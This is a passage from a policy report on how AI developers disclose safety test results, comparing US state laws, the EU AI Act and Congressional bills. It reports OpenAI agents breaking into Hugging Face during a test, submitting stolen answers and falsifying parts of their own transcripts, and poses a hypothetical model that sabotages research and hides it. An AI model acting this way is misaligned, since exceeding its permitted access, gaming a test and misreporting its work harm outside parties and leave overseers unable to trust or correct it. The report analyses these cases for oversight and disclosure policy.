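| Detailed report | The above, with methods, evidence and open questions | The August report on OpenAI's agents |

More disclosure is not always better at the lower levels. The earlier calculation showed that a bare statement can leave readers worse informed than no information would if they think a gagged evaluator is free to speak. Publishing the evaluator's terms alongside its name would remove much of this danger without revealing trade secrets.

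Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. It could have sensitive information redacted, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether any redaction materially affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted and explain why it rejected any important ones.

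Amodei has proposed similar limits, which would let a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The exception for commercially sensitive material is the weak point, because evidence that a company's safeguards fail could easily drive away customers. If the developer decides what counts as commercially sensitive, it could remove much of the unfavorable evidence without breaking the rule. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing disagreements that the developer and evaluator cannot resolve, which would at least show readers where to be suspicious.

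Quarterly reporting would also mean that a problem found just after one report stayed unpublished for about three months, plus the time needed for redaction. The last round of drafting and redaction at OpenAI took a week, from 19 to 26 August. For urgent problems, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nobody acts. This could get a problem fixed sooner, though the public might still have to wait for the report.

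They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. More developers might agree to assessments on these terms, but they could then withhold the worst results.

An exit clause does more damage when readers don't know about it. If they do know, they are likely to suspect bad results when a review produces no report, so developers with decent results should publish. But many readers may not make that inference, as happened in the laboratory experiments, and a developer could always say that it was protecting trade secrets. A notice such as "the developer blocked publication of the findings" would be much harder to miss than a statement that a review had taken place.

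## What the law now requires

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give outside evaluators access, so they can negotiate what those evaluators publish. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require other disclosures from large developers, which must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state. The European Union has its own rules. Much of this information goes to officials, who often cannot pass it on to the public.

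### Who must report what

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025; full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026; provisions in New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026; provisions in Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

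The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

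- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Tests for bias, privacy or harm to individual users therefore mostly fall outside these laws.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

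| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| What they must test | Catastrophic risk, by methods they choose | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Systemic risk, including by adversarial testing |
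| Report at release | Public summary of risk assessments and results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | Model report to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Summary to the Emergency Management Agency, normally every three months | Part of the model report |
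| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What reaches the public | Safety framework and release report | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
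| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

All three states also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois penalties in the table come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates enactment.

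The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. In California, only the state attorney general can sue to collect the fine, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers.

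### How much choice remains

The state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. None of the laws lists the tests a developer must run. A specific promise, such as testing every new model for biological risks before release, becomes legally binding once it is in the framework, but a vague promise is much harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found that vagueness was the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks.

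Under these laws, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. State law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer in the earlier example could now be breaking the law if it reported its eight passes and left out its two failures. It would have a defence if its statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

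The developer could still leave out a great deal. The duty covers assessments made under the framework, so a bad result from an early snapshot or a researcher's side project may not count. Developers do not have to state how many times they ran a test. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not whether those evaluators were free to publish. A release report can therefore lawfully give the false impression that they were, which is worse than having no outside evaluator.

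Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers should at least be able to see that something is missing. But if a developer only has to publish a summary, it can often leave out a detail without redacting anything.

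### Compulsory and voluntary audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

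The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to test any models. The law bans misleading statements, so a careful auditor would have reason to compare the published summaries with the underlying results. This makes the auditor the only outsider in these state laws with a clear right to look for results that a developer left out.

The public may not learn everything the auditor finds. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it makes the redactions itself. Even the state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, take no notes and keep what it sees confidential.

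California took a voluntary approach with two bills that the governor signed on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", but does not require any developer to hire one.

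These organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to report what they found at any company. A developer has one legal reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the court can take an audit into account, although the audit does not settle the case. The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. The register should help people find out who audits AI companies, but it will not include the audit results.

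### Models that only the developer uses

Developers must publish a release report only once they deploy a model, which the state laws define as making it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as deployment. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have had to publish a report on that model.

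A large developer must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

The developer has to send a summary only of the assessments it carries out. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule can reward a company for assessing risks less thoroughly, or not at all, unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessment. The framework offers some protection because it must describe how the company assesses internal risks and the company must follow it, but the company writes the framework itself.

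The summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The states differ on which other officials may see them.

- **California:** The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets it send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention sending them the internal-use summaries.
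- **New York:** The office may send the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. They remain exempt from records requests after it does so.
- **Illinois:** The law follows California's on this point. It permits officials to pass on incident reports, but does not mention the summaries.

Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security threats, and state agencies often lack the expertise to act on them. A California emergency office could receive a warning about a model's ability to hack infrastructure and have no clear authority to share it with the federal government.

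From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must write an annual report, but it will not fill the gap because it will contain only anonymised totals of critical safety incidents. Agencies in New York and Illinois may also include any other information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so their annual reports could describe trends in internal use. New York's first report is due at the start of 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

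In Europe, the model report that a developer sends to the AI Office under the Code must describe how the developer uses the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must disclose or make public. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the EU share some of what it learns with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might one day learn about an American company's model from the EU.

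### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states require a developer to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The definition of that term has four clauses and, as Arnold and Llerena note, is identical in all three laws.

| Clause | What has to happen | An event that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | A rival government steals a model and nobody has yet been hurt |
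| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | An attack by a model causes $200 million of damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | A model copies itself to outside computers and hurts nobody |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides a minor mistake in its work |

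A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Theft of the weights is therefore one of the most serious incidents a developer could face, but the weights clause does not require a theft to be reported until somebody is injured.

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This rules out most alignment test results, because testing whether a model will deceive its developer usually means designing a test to elicit deception. Poor results on capability and safeguard tests do not involve deception, so a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon is not an incident.

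### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena rule out every clause except the one on deception. That clause applies only if all three of its elements are present.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena also consider a more innocent reading, that the agents used every available means to solve the task. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception.

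The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. The attack began during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company or attack another one.

The hardest element to prove is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited damage is much less serious than an event that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. Hacking skill does raise the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in capability. But the law lists cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the break-in involved both. This seems a reasonable basis for reporting it, though a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against doing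 so.

That doubt matters because the developer decides first whether to report. Officials may need the facts in a report to tell whether the event qualifies, but they get those facts only if the developer decides that it does. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so Hugging Face could presumably have done so, but officials do not have to review such reports.

A duty to report would not have made OpenAI act faster in this case. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after its discovery. If the reporting period began with the discovery, California's deadline was 4 August, and a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 23 July.

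The report would not have contained much either. The states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI's 37-page account in August included far more. New York's office can require more by regulation, including information after an incident, and this power could prove more useful than the shorter deadline.

The EU Code would have covered the break-in more easily, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable within five days even if nobody is injured. But it is less clear whether the Code applies to a model that the developer has not put on the European market, and the EU could not yet impose fines in July.

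### What an internal evaluator may lawfully report

SB 53 sometimes overrides contracts that require internal evaluators to keep bad results secret. A developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the authorities, or retaliate against one who does. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably include people who test models for hacking ability or deception, but probably not people who test for political bias.

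The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An evaluator who knows that a published summary left out a serious failure may find the violation easier to show than the danger, because comparing two documents takes less judgement than predicting a catastrophe.

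Employees can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Sharing reports with directors could help when bad news is passed only partway up a company, as the early warnings were at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

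An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This is hard to prove for a company that fires someone soon after a complaint.

SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect disclosures to journalists, so the insiders who spoke to Mills could not rely on it for those conversations. It also covers only employees, so it excludes an embedded evaluator who works for an organisation such as METR. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from records requests. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The only information the attorney general will publish about these reports is anonymised totals, in an annual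 report to the legislature and the governor starting in 2027.

Illinois protects a similar group of employees, who can also report to its emergency management agency. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill lacks California's special rules on legal fees and the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an evaluator there would have to rely on other employment laws.

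### Investors and consumers

The United States has no federal law on disclosing dangerous AI behaviour, but AI developers must obey general securities and consumer protection laws. CNA explained in September how these apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations.

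Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This is a poor measure of danger to the public, since a delay to a popular product may affect next year's profits more than a flaw that could help a terrorist. The cyber rule also suits a company that was hacked better than the company whose model did the hacking, and it doesn't cover a bad test result, which is not a cyber incident.

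These rules apply only to some developers. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly listed, but they are so large that a fault in one AI model may not be material to them. A company whose main product is a single family of models would find it harder to argue that a serious fault did not matter to investors. If such a company offered its shares to the public, it would have to describe the main risks in a prospectus. It could meet much of that duty by warning that its models might behave unexpectedly, though this could mislead investors if the company knew the models had already done so.

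Regulation FD, the rule against private briefings, would not force a listed developer such as Meta to publish a bad evaluation result, because a company can comply by telling nobody. A developer with no listed securities is generally outside the rule and can brief its investors without telling the public.

Consumer law applies whether or not a company is listed, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. According to CNA, these could include misrepresenting a system's safety by concealing known weaknesses, or making claims about safeguards that turn out to be inaccurate. A developer takes a legal risk if it advertises strong protection against jailbreaks while its own tests show frequent failures. Making no claim about jailbreaks is less risky, so the law may encourage vague promises.

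All 50 states also require companies to notify people about breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. These laws would matter if a model got into customer records, but a test in a closed environment exposes nobody's data.

### One alarming result with no victim

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer tests whether a model will sabotage a research project and hide what it did. The model does so in 12 of 100 runs. Nobody is hurt and no outside system is affected. The developer uses the model internally and has no plans to release it.

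In California, the result does not count as a critical safety incident, because the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. The model is not for release, so there is no public report. If the developer counts the test as part of its assessment of internal risk, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services within about three months. The result goes no further than that office, and the summary may omit the figure of 12 runs.

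New York's office would receive a similar summary and could send it to other agencies. The office could also mention the problem in its next annual report, without revealing trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. The public might then learn that some developer had seen sabotage in a test, but not necessarily which one.

Illinois would also get a summary, and its compulsory audit could also make the result public. If the framework required the developer to stop using any model that sabotaged more than 10% of runs, and the developer kept using one, the auditor should report the violation. The developer would have to publish the auditor's report but could redact details that it considered trade secrets. If the framework set no such limit, the auditor might have nothing to report. California's voluntary audit scheme would reveal nothing more unless the developer hired an auditor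 and published the findings.

In Europe, the result would probably stay inside the company, because the developer must give the AI Office a model report only for models it puts on the EU market. If it later decided to sell the model there, the AI Office should see the result, and the public might get a summary. A release in the United States would also require the developer to publish a summary of the risk assessment.

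A listed developer would have to consider whether the result was material to investors, but the four-day rule would not apply because there was no cyber incident. The FTC would have a case only if the developer had misrepresented the model's safety. CNA similarly concludes that a company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose alarming behaviour in tests unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

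If the evaluator who ran the test worked in California and had reasonable cause to believe that the 12 runs revealed a specific and substantial danger, she could still report them to the attorney general despite any confidentiality agreement. The attorney general could alert the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public would see her report only as part of an anonymised total.

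## Proposals for mandatory reporting and access

Under state law, a developer can keep a bad test result from the public if it never releases the model. Most proposals for new rules would give more people access to such results, but they differ on whether the public would get access and whether developers would have to run the tests at all.

### Six kinds of rule

The developer in the earlier example ran ten safety tests and published only the eight that its model passed. The table shows what the public would have learned under each of six rules, assuming the developer ran the same tests and obeyed the rule.

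| Rule | What the public would learn | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication of results and methods | All ten results | Nothing from these ten tests |
| Public summary, with details for officials | The two failures, in general terms | Whatever the summary blurs |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing directly | Both failures, unless the regulator discloses them |
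| Compulsory access for outside evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish | Findings they must keep secret |
| Public register of tests begun | That two of ten tests have no published result | The scores, and any unregistered tests |
| Periodic reports, whether or not there is a release | The results by a fixed date, if the reports are public | Whatever the reports need not cover |

Full publication would tell the public the most, but it would also reveal jailbreak methods and test questions. A public summary could be almost as useful if the reporting rule specified which numbers it must contain. If the rule required only a summary, a developer whose model failed two of ten tests could write that it "performed well in most tests". That would be accurate but much less informative than the number of failures, which can be published without revealing any method.

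Under confidential reporting, a regulator could press for repairs, but the public would still see eight passes. Doctors were in a similar position when they saw mostly positive drug trials while the FDA held the full results. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to share some of what they learn with the public and vulnerable companies. For example, a company needs to know if its software has a flaw that an AI model can exploit.

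Compulsory access would let evaluators look for results that the developer has not reported. It would also ease pressure on the investigators at OpenAI, who worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. But a developer that could choose its evaluator might still replace a critic with someone friendlier. The rule would work better if a regulator chose or approved the evaluator.

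A public register would list each test before it began, with the model snapshot, the planned number of runs and the reasons the developer could give for discarding a run. In the earlier example of hidden runs, if readers trusted an entry showing that a clean result came from a single run, their estimate of the danger would fall from 53% to 31%.

It is hard to decide which tests a developer should have to register. Engineers often try things informally, and a developer could run tests privately first and register only those it expected to pass. An auditor could discourage this by comparing the register with a random sample of the company's logs. Even with an imperfect register, readers would know which results to ask for, and the register would reveal almost nothing that a competitor or an attacker could use.

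Periodic reports would cover models that never reach the market. Arnold and Llerena add that evaluation groups such as METR say fixed dates remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. However, a result may have to wait for the next report.

OpenAI took an average of 90 days to publish five misalignment cases with known discovery dates. If it had published every known case on the last day of each quarter, the average would have been 49 days. The three cases from May would have come out 78 days sooner, and the other two 14 days later. This calculation allows no time for writing and redaction. A periodic rule could still let companies publish urgent news early.

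### A report on models used internally

A duty to report on internal models achieves little unless the law specifies what the report must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are the internal models related to the public ones? How do they score on tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of the company's internal computing for running models do they use? |
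| Usage | What tasks do they do? Do they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review? |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls are in place? Has the developer tried to get a model to fool them consistently? How do the models score on tests of misalignment? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? What will the company do if it sees worrying behaviour? |

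Readers could interpret test results better if they knew how a model is used and supervised. For example, a model that sabotages 12 of 100 test runs is more worrying if it works unsupervised for days on its successor's training system than if a person checks every change it makes.

Charnock and colleagues would keep public disclosures general. A company might publish the kinds of task its models do and tell only regulators or trusted outsiders which parts of the training system the models work on. It could tell auditors how a new internal model relates to its public ones, then tell the public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues also suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

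Companies already volunteer some information about their internal use of AI. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has published an estimate that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average.

The list calls for developers to describe their testing, but its examples do not include a full account of tests or the number of runs. A company could answer the question about fooling its monitors by describing only the experiment that went best. Selective reporting would be harder if the list also included how many tests a company began, finished and abandoned each quarter.

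The suggested capability tests may also become less useful. Charnock and colleagues name RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure skill at AI research and programming, but note that the strongest models may be approaching the maximum score on both. A law that named particular tests would therefore need regular updates.

### Would developers test less?

A developer that must publish bad news may prefer not to look for it, like the seller in Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 model.

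Steven Shavell (1994) argued that sellers who are allowed to hide bad news can have too much incentive to investigate their products, partly because they can still sell a bad product to buyers who assume it is average. Mandatory disclosure removes that gain. But testing an AI model can also protect people who never buy it, so more testing may be worthwhile than the market would pay for.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) applied the argument to dangerous products. They found that compulsory disclosure is better for information firms already have, but voluntary disclosure tends to encourage firms to gather more.

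A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a test costs a developer 0.5 and gives it information worth 1, such as how to improve the model. Publishing a clean result brings in extra sales worth 2. The result has a 30% chance of being bad, and publishing a bad result costs the developer 10. Having to report a bad result only to a regulator, in confidence, costs it 2. If the developer doesn't test, it gains and loses nothing.

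| Rule | Value of testing to the developer | Does it test? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| May hide bad results | −0.5 + 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9 | Yes | Clean results only |
| Must publish every result | 1.9 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.1 | No | Nothing |
| Must report bad results to a regulator | 1.9 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 | Yes | Clean results, and anything the regulator discloses |

If a developer would skip a test to avoid publishing a bad result, mandatory publication leaves the public with less information than it had when the developer could withhold bad results. Requiring the developer to report results only to a regulator keeps the test going, but the public benefits only if the regulator discloses the result or the developer fixes the fault.

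With these costs, a duty to publish would stop the developer from testing only if it thought the chance of a bad result was above about 21%. It would therefore skip the doubtful models, which are the ones the public most needs tested. Under the regulator's rule, it would skip testing only if it thought the chance was above 62.5%.

The regulator's rule works only if a bad result costs the developer little. Several pending proposals would let the government stop a release or shut a model down, and a result that led to either could cost the developer far more than 2. If the cost exceeds about 6.3, the developer in the example stops testing, even though the result stays confidential.

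Given the same threshold, the law could keep a duty to publish if it let the developer repair a fault before announcing it. The developer might then lose 4 from the announcement instead of 10. Testing would be worth 0.7, so the developer would test, and the public would learn about the fault, but late. This works only for repairable faults, and the law would need a final date for publishing the others.

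### A duty to test

All these calculations assume that the developer may decline to test. If the law requires both the test and its publication, the developer compares a loss of 1.1 from testing with the expected penalty for skipping it. If a regulator is certain to catch a skipped test, the developer tests when the fine is above 1.1. If the regulator catches only one in ten, the fine must be above 11.

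Customers can impose the same penalty. If buyers avoid models with no published test, and a developer would lose more than 1.1 in sales by not testing, it will test without the threat of a fine. Large businesses and government agencies could make published results a condition of purchase. This would not affect models that the developer never meant to sell.

Skipping a test is easier to detect than running a weak one. Suppose a weaker test costs 0.1, finds a third of the faults and gives the developer information worth 0.3. It produces a bad result 10% of the time, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the developer. A developer that may choose its own test would pick this one and publish the result. The public would see a clean result 90% of the time, but about 22% of those results would come from faulty models.

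Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments alongside any duty to report them. Someone has to write those standards, check the logs, judge whether the testers seriously tried to bring out the model's abilities, and revise the standards as models change. A regulator would need staff with much the same skills as the people it inspects. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid evaluation reporting can encourage gaming, so a fixed list of tests would not save much of this work.

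The figures in these examples are invented, and the real ones may be quite different. Developers that volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did about Opus 5.5's refusals, presumably expect it to harm them less than the example assumes. A developer that expected a scandal would behave more like the one in the table. It is therefore uncertain how AI developers would respond to compulsory publication, but a law that also requires testing is safer than one that requires only publication.

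### Misuse, trade secrets, spoiled tests and racing

The objection about misuse is strongest for jailbreaks. In response, the AAIMES Network proposes giving the public a general description of the data and set-up, and sending the methods securely to the developer or a government institute. For tests about weapons, an evaluator can explain how it created and checked the questions, and perhaps publish made-up examples, without releasing the real ones.

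Even then, attackers may be able to work out a method from a careful description. A result can also show them which weakness to look for, which is a reason to delay publication until the weakness is fixed. Neither problem justifies withholding a failure rate permanently.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding details about how a company works. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosing an internal model could reveal a new training run well before release, and that describing in detail how staff use it could show competitors a new technique. They suggest short delays, high-level summaries and confidential access for outsiders. Anthropic has already shared internal documents with METR and answered its questions for a review of sabotage risks.

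These remedies work less well when a company can't explain the danger without revealing the secret. If an unusual training method caused a model to deceive its developer, readers would want to know about the method, and so would the company's competitors. A trusted evaluator could at least tell the public whether the company's explanation was convincing. The objection that disclosure helps competitors is weak for most other results, since a competitor probably couldn't copy anything from learning that a model failed 12 of 100 runs.

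The AAIMES Network proposes keeping some test questions private so that publication doesn't spoil the whole test, then comparing a model's scores on the private and public parts. If the model does much better on the public part, it was probably trained on those questions. Evaluators disagree about how many questions to hold back. The network thinks the private share may have to be large, since developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

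This is a reason to keep the questions private, but the scores can still be published. Readers, however, cannot judge the quality of a developer's secret test. The network suggests that impartial outsiders, including government institutes, keep the private questions and run the tests, which would address both problems.

The last objection is that disclosure could speed up a race between companies, especially if it revealed that a company was shifting computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only normalised or general figures, and giving exact ones to regulators or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

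That seems a reasonable compromise, although the figures most likely to alarm competitors would also help the public see how quickly companies are automating AI research. The objection hardly applies to failed safety tests. A company that learns a rival's model sabotages its work has little reason to hurry, and may check its own models for the same fault.

Charnock and colleagues also admit that they cannot fully protect developers from embarrassment. An outsider who learns that a model works for days with little supervision may object, however carefully the company words its report. One reason to tell outsiders is that they might object, so embarrassment is a weak reason for secrecy.

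### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering several proposals, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January.

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill combines a public summary, confidential reports and compulsory access for outsiders (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its release reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk closely resemble those in the state laws.

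Officials would learn more than they do under the state laws. A developer that redacted a public document would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, while the state laws only require it to keep a copy. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and could write them so that developers had to run adequate tests.

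The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued. If each unit in the earlier example is worth $10 million, a developer certain of being caught would run the test only if it faced a fine above $11 million. The maximum fines in state law are far below that, but the bill's maximum daily fine would add up to $11 million in 11 days.

The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report it. The bill does not define loss of control, but the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. The takeover of an internal service by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered on 5 July, might also have qualified. In that case, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in began.

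That report would have been confidential, and the public would later have seen only anonymised totals. Like the state laws, the bill excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover internal models. At least every six months, it would send its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before the government saw it. The assessment would have to describe any material limits on the organisation's access.

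The public would probably see less of this work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a redacted version of a separate yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The summary mentions no such duty for the six-monthly assessments. PolicyRisk (2026), an unofficial guide to the bill, says the assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

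A developer could also delay its public report if, for security reasons, it released a model under confidentiality obligations. This might apply to a powerful hacking model that only approved partners may use. The government would get the report immediately, but the public might wait until a wider release.

The July version of the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress were slow to fix a gap in the law, states could not easily fill it.

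Trahan is now rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The last change would bring the bill closer to addressing Charnock and colleagues' questions about internal use.

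The bill may lose Republican support because of the rewrite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published an outline of the new version on 19 November, but there was still no bill text a week later, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

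### Other bills in Congress

Other bills are meant mainly to inform the government of dangers or let it stop them. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

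The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get 30 more, MeriTalk reports. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. These reviews would be compulsory, unlike the voluntary ones that began this year. But the public might learn no more than it does now, and a model kept inside the company would not trigger a review.

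The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

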